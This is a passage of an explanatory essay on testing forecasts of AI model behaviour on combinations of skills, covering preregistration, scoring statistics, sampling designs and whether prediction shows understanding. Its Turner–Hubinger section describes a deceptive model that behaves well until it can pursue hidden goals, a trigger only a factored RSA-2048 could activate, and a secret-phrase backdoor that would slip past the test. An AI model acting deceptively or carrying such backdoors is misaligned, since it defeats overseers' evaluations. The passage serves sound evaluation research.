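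A forecaster could still cheat by registering five different files and revealing only the one that scored best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect of repeated tries for someone who holds a data set of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must reveal a random tenth. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time. With five secret draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time, and the holder can show only that one.

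To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the parties agree in advance on a name for the audit and on a set of servers, each of which accepts only one registration under that name. After the draw, the auditor checks what the servers received, so nobody can abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. This works if at least one server follows the protocol. It also requires the parties to be identifiable, because someone who can invent new identities can try as many times as they like.

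### Too many combinations to write by hand

The number of ways to choose k skills from a list of n is n! / (k! × (n − k)!). For 100 skills, this gives

triples: (100 × 99 × 98) / 6 = 161,700

sets of five: (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / 120 = 75,287,520

A person who spent ten seconds on each triple would need 56 eight-hour days, so forecasters have to submit a program for lists of this length. The program could be the additive model or a rule such as "0.2 if both skills are figures of speech, otherwise multiply the separate scores".

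The program must always give the same forecast for the same combination, so the forecaster has to hash its data and any random seeds along with it. The program also has to run without a connection to the model, because otherwise it could get the answer by running the test item on the model.

The requirement to forecast everything is also useful because a program has to apply the same reasons to all 161,700 triples, including many that its author never thought about. Someone who explains failures only after seeing them can use a different reason for each.

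### What a developer can find out in private

No hash can tell an evaluator what a forecaster did before publishing it. A developer with access to its own model can draw a few hundred combinations, run them and use the success rate as its forecast for the average. The uncertainty of this estimate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. With a rate of 60% and 400 runs, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the estimate will be within five points of the truth about 95% of the time. It makes almost no difference whether there are thousands of combinations or millions, and Yu and colleagues likewise found a few hundred runs enough for Skill-Mix. An official test with 100 draws is itself only accurate to within about ten points. The developer's forecast would look excellent, and it would require no understanding of the model.

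Forecasts for individual combinations are harder to get this way. The 400 runs cover 0.25% of the triples and have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the 100 test items. But the developer can fit an additive model to the 400 results, in which each of the 100 skills appears about 12 times. If other forecasters have only the separate scores, they are at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they understand the AI model.

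Longer lists are also less of an obstacle to a company than to a researcher. A developer that can run 1,000 ten-second requests at a time could test every triple in 27 minutes and every set of five in about nine days. The 190 pairs in the small example would take seconds. A test of the developer itself therefore requires either the restricted access that Chan describes or a complete log of the developer's runs, shared with all forecasters.

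Another option is to make the forecast before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did something similar for a different purpose, to stop researchers from trying settings until one produces the result they want. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered their data, 11 configurations and analysis rules for models that four companies had yet to release. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, and five more followed.

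For combinations, forecasters could register a program that takes a model's scores on the separate skills and returns a forecast for every combination. When a new model comes out, the evaluator measures those scores and runs the program. Only the company that developed the model could have run the model beforehand, so this method works better for comparing outside forecasters than for examining a developer.

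### Comparing two forecasters on the same 100 pairs

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, is a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by writing what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the model has a 70% chance of success, forecasting 100% worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Some papers, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so readers need to check the version before comparing published scores.

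Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of the 20 writing skills, and that eight of the skills are figures of speech. The independence rule gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for every pair. A mechanistic forecaster has traced the model's processing and believes that all figures of speech compete for one internal channel. She writes 0.2 for the 28 pairs made up of two figures of speech, and 0.81 for the other 162. The beacon then selects 100 pairs, and the evaluator runs each one once. These are invented results:

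| Pairs drawn | Number | Successes | Independence rule | Mechanistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two figures of speech | 15 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| All others | 85 | 69 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The independence rule was right to expect success on 71 pairs and wrong on 29:

(71 × 0.19² + 29 × 0.81²) / 100 ≈ 0.216

The mechanistic forecaster scores

(69 × 0.19² + 16 × 0.81² + 2 × 0.8² + 13 × 0.2²) / 100 ≈ 0.148

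Lower scores are better, so the mechanistic forecaster beats the independence rule by 0.068. The size of this lead is easier to judge against a baseline. Someone who knew only the overall success rate of 71% and forecast 0.71 every time would score 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.206. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) defines the *Brier skill score* as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to this baseline. It is 0.28 for the mechanistic forecaster and −0.05 for the independence rule, which did slightly worse than the baseline.

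Could the lead be luck? The two forecasts differ on only 15 pairs, so only these can affect it. If f and g are the two forecasts for a pair and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(sum of (f − g)²) / n = √(15 × 0.61²) / 100 ≈ 0.024

This uses a shortcut from *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012). The exact formula contains p × (1 − p) for each pair's unknown probability of success. That product is never more than 1/4, so using 1/4 in its place gives a cautious answer. The 95% interval for the lead is then about 0.02 to 0.11. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) supports choosing one forecaster over the other only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, as it does here.

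The interval should be computed for the difference between the scores, not for each score. The separate intervals would be about 0.16 to 0.27 and 0.10 to 0.19, and their overlap could wrongly suggest that the test was inconclusive. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the 85 pairs on which the forecasters agree, and it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares forecasting systems question by question for the same reason.

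The interval is probably still too narrow, because it treats the 15 pairs as independent even though they all come from the same eight skills. If the model has trouble with irony, up to seven of the pairs could fail for that one reason. The evaluator can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of skills, with replacement, and recomputing the lead for the pairs within each set. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) resamples questions in a similar way, keeping each question's five forecasts together. With only eight skills, though, the best solution would be to repeat the test with other figures of speech.

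The independence rule is also a weak baseline. An additive model fitted to data that included failures on some of the 28 pairs might have done as well as the mechanistic forecaster. The evaluator should therefore commit the strongest available behavioural forecasts at the same time as the mechanistic forecast.

### Which combinations to draw

A simple random draw would usually include about 10 to 20 pairs with two figures of speech. A *stratified* draw instead fixes the number taken from each group. There are 28 pairs with two figures of speech, 96 with one and 66 with none, so a proportional draw would take 15, 50 and 35. Every test then contains enough of each kind, and the estimated average over all pairs is usually more precise.

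An evaluator who wants to decide between two forecasters should go further and *oversample* the combinations on which they disagree. Testing all 28 disputed pairs reduces the standard error of the lead, measured over the whole list of 190, to at most

√(28 × 0.61²) / 190 ≈ 0.017

We can learn more about which forecaster is better from 28 well-chosen runs than from 100 random ones. The evaluator should still draw some of the other pairs, because both forecasters may be badly wrong about them.

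The results need weighting afterwards, or the disputed pairs would distort the average. If the evaluator tests all 28 disputed pairs and 72 of the other 162, each of the 72 results has to stand for 2.25 pairs. In general,

estimated average = (1 / N) × sum of (result / probability of drawing it)

where N is the number of combinations on the list. This works only if every combination has some chance of being drawn. The beacon can handle unequal chances. NIST gives the example of an audit that picks officials in proportion to a risk score, even though the data behind the score stay private.

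Oversampling disputed pairs requires changing the order of the steps, because nobody can find those pairs while the forecasts are sealed. Once all the hashes are public, forecasters can reveal their files before the draw without being able to change them. The formula for the weights has to be public before the reveal, and graders shouldn't see the forecasts.

Many software bugs appear only when two particular settings occur together, so testers choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. A *covering design* does the same for skills. With 20 skills, 21 sets of five can include all 190 pairs, whereas 21 random sets would include only about 129 on average.

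This is an efficient way to look for pairs that cause trouble, but it has drawbacks as a test of forecasts. Each set of five contains ten pairs, so a failure doesn't show which pair was responsible. If the model fails most sets of five, as GPT-4 did on Skill-Mix, the evaluator learns little about any pair from the failures. The 21 sets are also not a random sample of the 15,504 possible ones. The evaluator can fix this by using the beacon to assign skills to places in the design. Every set of five then has the same chance of being included, so the average over the 21 sets is an unbiased estimate of the average over all possible sets.

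### Combinations that make no sense

Some combinations are impossible. No model can both "answer in one word" and use "modus ponens", so failing that pair shows nothing about the model. Removing such pairs is reasonable, but an evaluator who removes them after seeing the answers will be tempted to excuse failures. If a model passes 60 of 100 pairs and the evaluator then discards ten of the failures as unfair, the model's success rate rises to 67%.

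The cleanest solution is to remove skills that are hard to combine with others before anyone makes a forecast, as Yu and colleagues did when they compiled their list. Their scores therefore apply only to skills that combine fairly easily, but a model in use will also get requests for awkward combinations.

Nobody can check all 161,700 triples in advance. NIST warns that a random selection procedure has to provide for selected items that turn out to be unusable. An evaluator could have three judges review each drawn combination, without seeing the model's answer or any forecast, and discard it if at least two consider it impossible. The next combination in the shuffled order would replace it. The evaluator should publish the discarded combinations so that readers can check whether one forecaster benefited from the removals.

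Forecasters might disagree about which combinations are impossible, and this is sometimes part of what they are forecasting. A person may think nobody could fit a metaphor and a syllogism into one sentence, and a model may then do it. The judges should therefore discard only combinations whose instructions contradict each other, not those that merely look difficult.

### A study with stored predictions

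In *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported several tests in which they stored all predictions before collecting the results. Unlike the text above, they use "skill" to mean a set of written instructions that a user gives to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), such as a procedure for a medical calculation. They wanted to predict whether a given set of instructions would help with a given task.

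They define the gain as the agent's chance of success with the instructions minus its chance without them. For example, an agent might succeed 80% of the time on each of two tasks with the instructions, but without them succeed 80% of the time on one and 40% on the other. The gains would then be 0 and 40 percentage points. Someone who recorded only the successes with the instructions would miss this difference.

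Their method, SkillDelta, uses only the agent's behaviour. The researchers run an agent on many tasks with and without the instructions to measure the gain on each. For a new task, the program finds the old tasks with the most similar wording and averages their gains, giving closer matches more weight. If three similar tasks had gains of +1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted gain would be 0.3, and the agent would get the instructions.

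The main results are retrospective, but in four further tests with the model Qwen-Turbo, the researchers stored the predictions first. The AUROC measures how well the predictions separate tasks where the instructions helped from the others (0.5 is chance). The last column compares the agent's success rate with its rate when it never used the instructions.

| Test | Earlier tasks | New tasks | AUROC | Gain in success rate |
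|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need tools (ToolQA) | 96 | 160 | 0.75 | 20 points |
| Medical calculations (MedCalc) | 440 | 660 | 0.72 | 16 points |
| Programming (BigCodeBench), 20 earlier tasks per group | 200 | 150 | 0.72 | 2 points |
| Programming, remaining tasks in their natural mixture | 350 | 200 | 0.50 | 7 points |

The first three results show that stored predictions can be moderately good when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In the last test, the mixture of tasks changed, and the predictions were no more accurate than chance about which tasks would benefit from the instructions. The agent's success rate was still seven points higher than without instructions. This is probably because the instructions help on average, so an agent that uses them often will gain even if it picks the tasks badly. The success rate alone would not have revealed that the individual predictions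 had failed.

The retrospective results support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that success was 4.3 points higher on average with SkillDelta than with giving out the instructions at random equally often. Of that gain, 3.7 points came from knowing which groups of tasks benefit and only 0.6 from choosing between tasks within a group. The evidence for this within-group gain was clear only on ToolQA.

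The researchers used different settings for the four tests, and the two programming tests followed an earlier pilot. More importantly for forecasts about combinations, Xu and colleagues state that none of the tests involved unseen skills. Each programming task came with two to six sets of instructions, in 575 different bundles, but the researchers did not design the tests around new bundles. To do so, they could collect results for some bundles and store predictions for others that combine the same instructions in new ways.

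## What does an accurate forecast show about understanding?

An accurate forecast shows that the forecaster knew something relevant to the results, but it doesn't show what that was. The forecaster may know how the model works, how similar models usually perform, or just which tasks are hard. In 2023, two AI safety researchers, Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, argued about whether a more demanding test would require real understanding.

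### Turner's proposal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), Turner proposed requiring developers of powerful models to predict these probabilities without running the model. The government would supply hundreds of new prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developers' average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. Errors would count on a logarithmic scale, so predicting 4% instead of 2% would be as bad as predicting 40% instead of 20%. Developers could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well.

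Turner thought that developers probably couldn't make such fine predictions without truly understanding the model. The test would also reward them for building predictable models and for studying how models work. A developer that claimed to have changed an approved model only slightly could support that claim by predicting the new version's behavior. The test doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI might become dangerous.

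He admitted that the test might be impossible to pass, and that passing it for even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort. He thought an easier version, in which developers predict only which algorithm a model will write for a coding task, was far too easy. A yes-or-no forecast about a pair of skills contains even less detail, so by his standard it would be weak evidence of understanding.

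### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger had discussed prediction tests a few months earlier, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He worried that a deceptive model could pass any test of its behaviour, so he wanted evaluators to check whether developers understand what sort of model they have and why they got it. He saw no reason why skill at predicting the behaviour we can test should carry over to the behaviour we worry about, although prediction seemed a natural way to check understanding, because whether a model will turn against us is a question about its future behaviour.

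Some of that behaviour can't be tested. Hubinger gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If a model misbehaved only when its input contained the factors, no evaluator could produce the input needed to trigger the misbehaviour.

Hubinger also described two ways to predict a model without understanding it. Developers could become good at predicting web text, which language models learn to imitate, or they could train a similar model and see what it does. Turner replied under his own post that knowledge of web text would help only partly, and that his rule about helper systems prohibited using the similar model unless developers could predict that model too.

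Turner himself pointed out a gap in this rule. Developers might combine several systems that they can predict separately, and he thought that understanding the parts does not in general mean understanding the whole, so developers should also have to predict the combined system's outputs. Another commenter noted that anyone with a model's weights can predict a single multiplication inside it, which suggests that one could work through the whole model in small, predictable steps. Under the stricter rule, developers would have to predict the result of the whole chain of steps too. Held-out combinations raise the same question about skills, since someone who can predict a model's metaphors and its red herrings separately may still be unable to predict what it does when asked for both.

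Hubinger's main reply in the same discussion was about a superintelligent model that only pretends to be a predictor of web text. Developers could treat it as a nearly perfect predictor and be right every time, until it got a good opportunity to pursue its real goal. They would have shown only that they could predict its behavior on the kinds of input they could sample. Turner agreed that passing the test was not enough to show that a model is safe, and in June 2023 he removed his claim to the contrary from the post. He still suspected that a model's exact probabilities contain information about its internals, but conceded that many different algorithms might match a few hundred of those probabilities within the permitted error. He suggested also asking developers to predict what happens after someone edits the model's internal activity, which they could not do from knowledge of web text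 alone.

In March 2024, Turner withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal because he no longer believed in this kind of deception. His withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether prediction is a good test of understanding.

Hubinger was right that the test can't guarantee safety, but his objection is weaker for ordinary skills. An evaluator who draws pairs at random from a list of writing skills is testing what the forecasts are about. Hubinger wrote in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that tests of behaviour would likely be fine for capabilities, as opposed to a model's goals. The objection applies fully to combinations that aren't on the list. One commenter on Turner's post imagined a developer who trains a model to be stupid unless the prompt starts with a secret phrase. The developer could pass the test by predicting how the stupid model behaves, because the test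 would never include the dangerous combination of phrase and request.

### Chan's doubts

Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running. If a wider range of tests all suggest that a model is safe, the developer may be justified in believing this even if some results were surprising. For example, a developer who finds no dangerous failure in 1,000 random combinations can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, even after forecasting badly. If the developer had tested only 100 combinations, the results alone would support a limit of about 3%, even if every forecast had been correct.

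Forecasters may also differ too little for their scores to be informative. Chan considers it possible that people in general can't predict evaluation results very well. That would be useful to know, but there would be little point in testing each developer separately. Small differences also take many combinations to detect. Suppose one forecaster is right about 73% of combinations and another about 70%, and only one of them is right in 15% of cases. It would take about 640 combinations to reduce the margin of error for the gap between them to three percentage points.

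### Good scores without understanding

A forecaster can do well by knowing the task instead of the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts, for instance by matching biographies to professions. The other model had classified half of the texts wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the right answer would have scored 50%. But on several sets of texts, predictors that had seen none of the model's answers scored above 70%. Even if they were right about every text the model had classified correctly, they must have predicted at least

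(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 40%

of its errors. Some texts probably mislead most readers in the same way.

This weakens the evidence from forecasts of specific wrong answers. Somebody who had never seen the model might also guess that it will drop the modus ponens, which is hard to fit into a short text about sewing. The evaluator should therefore ask a few people who know nothing about the model to forecast its wrong answers too. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test and using new or difficult tasks. Their predictors were fairly small and didn't reason in writing, and the tasks were familiar, so the effect may be smaller for invented combinations.

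Easy items and very capable models cause a related problem, because always answering "yes" then leaves little room to do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with extra information − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An improvement from 95% to 97% gives a normalised gain of 0.4, while one from 60% to 62% gives only 0.05. But with 100 combinations, the first improvement is only two items, which could easily be luck, so the test still needs enough failures for the gain to be meaningful.

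Mayne and colleagues measured whether a model's explanations of its own answers help others to predict its other answers. Five language models acted as predictors. They saw, for example, that a model had diagnosed heart disease in one patient, then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. Reading the model's explanation improved their predictions, with a normalised gain of between 0.11 and 0.37 across the 18 models tested. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. The predictors evidently learnt something about the particular model, though from its outputs and not its internals. It is less clear whether such explanations would help with held-out combinations of skills, because the cases in this test were deliberately similar.

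### Bad scores despite understanding

A forecaster can also understand a model and score badly because its answers are partly random. If f is the forecast for a combination and p is the model's true success rate on it, the expected Brier score is

average of (f − p)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Part of the score comes from the forecaster's errors, and the rest comes from chance variation in the model's results. The evaluator can estimate the chance part by running every combination twice. If the model succeeds on a combination with probability p, two runs give different results with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), and chance adds half of that to the expected score. If the runs disagree on 32 of 100 pairs, chance therefore accounts for about 0.16. A forecaster with a score of 0.19 would then be close to the best possible result, although the score looks poor.

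The list of skills may also contribute to forecasting errors if a name like "carrying" covers several things that the model does separately. A forecaster who sees only the name can't tell which of those things a test item will require. Before running the prompts, the evaluator could let the forecaster read them and revise the forecasts. If the revised forecasts are much better, the names contributed to the errors.

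Chan adds that good predictions depend on understanding the test's set-up as well as the model. Forecasters should therefore get the marking rules and some graded examples.

### Comparisons that separate these explanations

An evaluator can check whether a forecast is specific to one model by also scoring it against the results of another model with similar single-skill scores. If the forecast is equally accurate for both, it probably reflects which combinations are hard for such models in general. That may still be useful to know, but it doesn't show how the two models differ.

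A comparison of forecasters with and without access to a model's internals needs several people in each group, because individuals differ in skill. Both groups should get the same behavioural results and the same amount of time. The group without access could receive internal measurements from a different model, without being told so. If both groups then do equally well, the measurements from the right model didn't help.

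Such a control is useful because extra information can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model. Poché and colleagues replaced the names of professions with labels such as "Class_1" so that predictors couldn't solve the task themselves. They then added a fake explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It improved predictions more than any of the real explanations, though it contained nothing about how the model worked.

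Forecasts of wrong answers are most informative when two accounts predict different errors. A mechanistic forecaster who thinks that later requests overwrite earlier ones predicts that "use metaphor and irony" will produce a text without metaphor, and that "use irony and metaphor" will produce one without irony. A behavioural forecaster who thinks the model is bad at irony predicts that irony will be missing both times. Both forecasters expect the model to fail on both prompts, so testing their accounts requires checking which skill is missing from each text. A missing skill that changes with the order of the requests would support the mechanistic account, although a general tendency to follow the last instruction would produce the same pattern.

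The evaluator could also read the forecasters' reasoning, as Chan suggests, but shouldn't give it too much credit for being well written. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that fluent explanations don't necessarily help predict a model's behavior. In their tests, sentences made by filling in a template helped substantially more.

### Does a useful account have to be true?

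Even a forecaster who does well in all these comparisons may have a false account of the model. An instrumentalist would say this doesn't matter, because an account of a model is a tool for prediction. Mayne and colleagues come close to this view when they define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. Li and colleagues' bracket networks also support it, since some attention heads helped predict a rule they were apparently suppressing.

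A realist wants an explanation to describe the actual causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They hold that research into mechanisms should produce causal explanations of what is actually in the network, and that evidence must be able to refute these explanations.

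The practical argument for realism is that a false account may work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic gives a very simple example of how an account can go wrong. A small network computes the absolute value of each number it receives:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained an easier-to-read network to imitate one that computes ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Olah repeated one input so often that it made up 5% of the training data. The imitation learnt a special unit for that input, although the original treats it like any other, so anyone who studied the imitation would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised something. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it doesn't measure how much such errors harm forecasts.

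In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied small Transformers that had learnt to close nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the numbers that determine where a network attends, as researchers often do to make a network easier to understand. On familiar arrangements of brackets, one simplified version made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Someone who used the simplified version to forecast the original would have expected failures that didn't happen.

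The same was true of wrong answers. Another simplified version attended to the wrong brackets in much the same way as the original up to the greatest nesting depth in the training data, but at greater depths their errors diverged. So a simplified version that correctly forecasts wrong answers on familiar inputs may not do so on new ones. Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap when networks trained on Java code had to complete code in other programming languages, but not when the Java code was more deeply nested.

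An instrumentalist can reply that the simplified versions failed as predictors, and that a test on new arrangements was enough to show this. This reply is good whenever an evaluator can run such a test. Without one, a forecaster needs a reason to expect a pattern to continue, and a correct causal account can provide it.

But a roughly true account can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues' networks find the matching bracket mainly by attending to the most recent one that is still open. When the researchers made a network attend only to the bracket it weighted most heavily, it did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, because the original also spreads some attention over other brackets. A forecaster who knew the main mechanism but not this detail would have been too optimistic.

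The difference between the two views matters most to a developer who wants to fix a failure. A regulator who only needs to know which pairs of skills will fail can use any reliable predictor. But if a developer disables part of the network because it predicts the failure, and that part was helping to prevent the failure, the failure may become more common.
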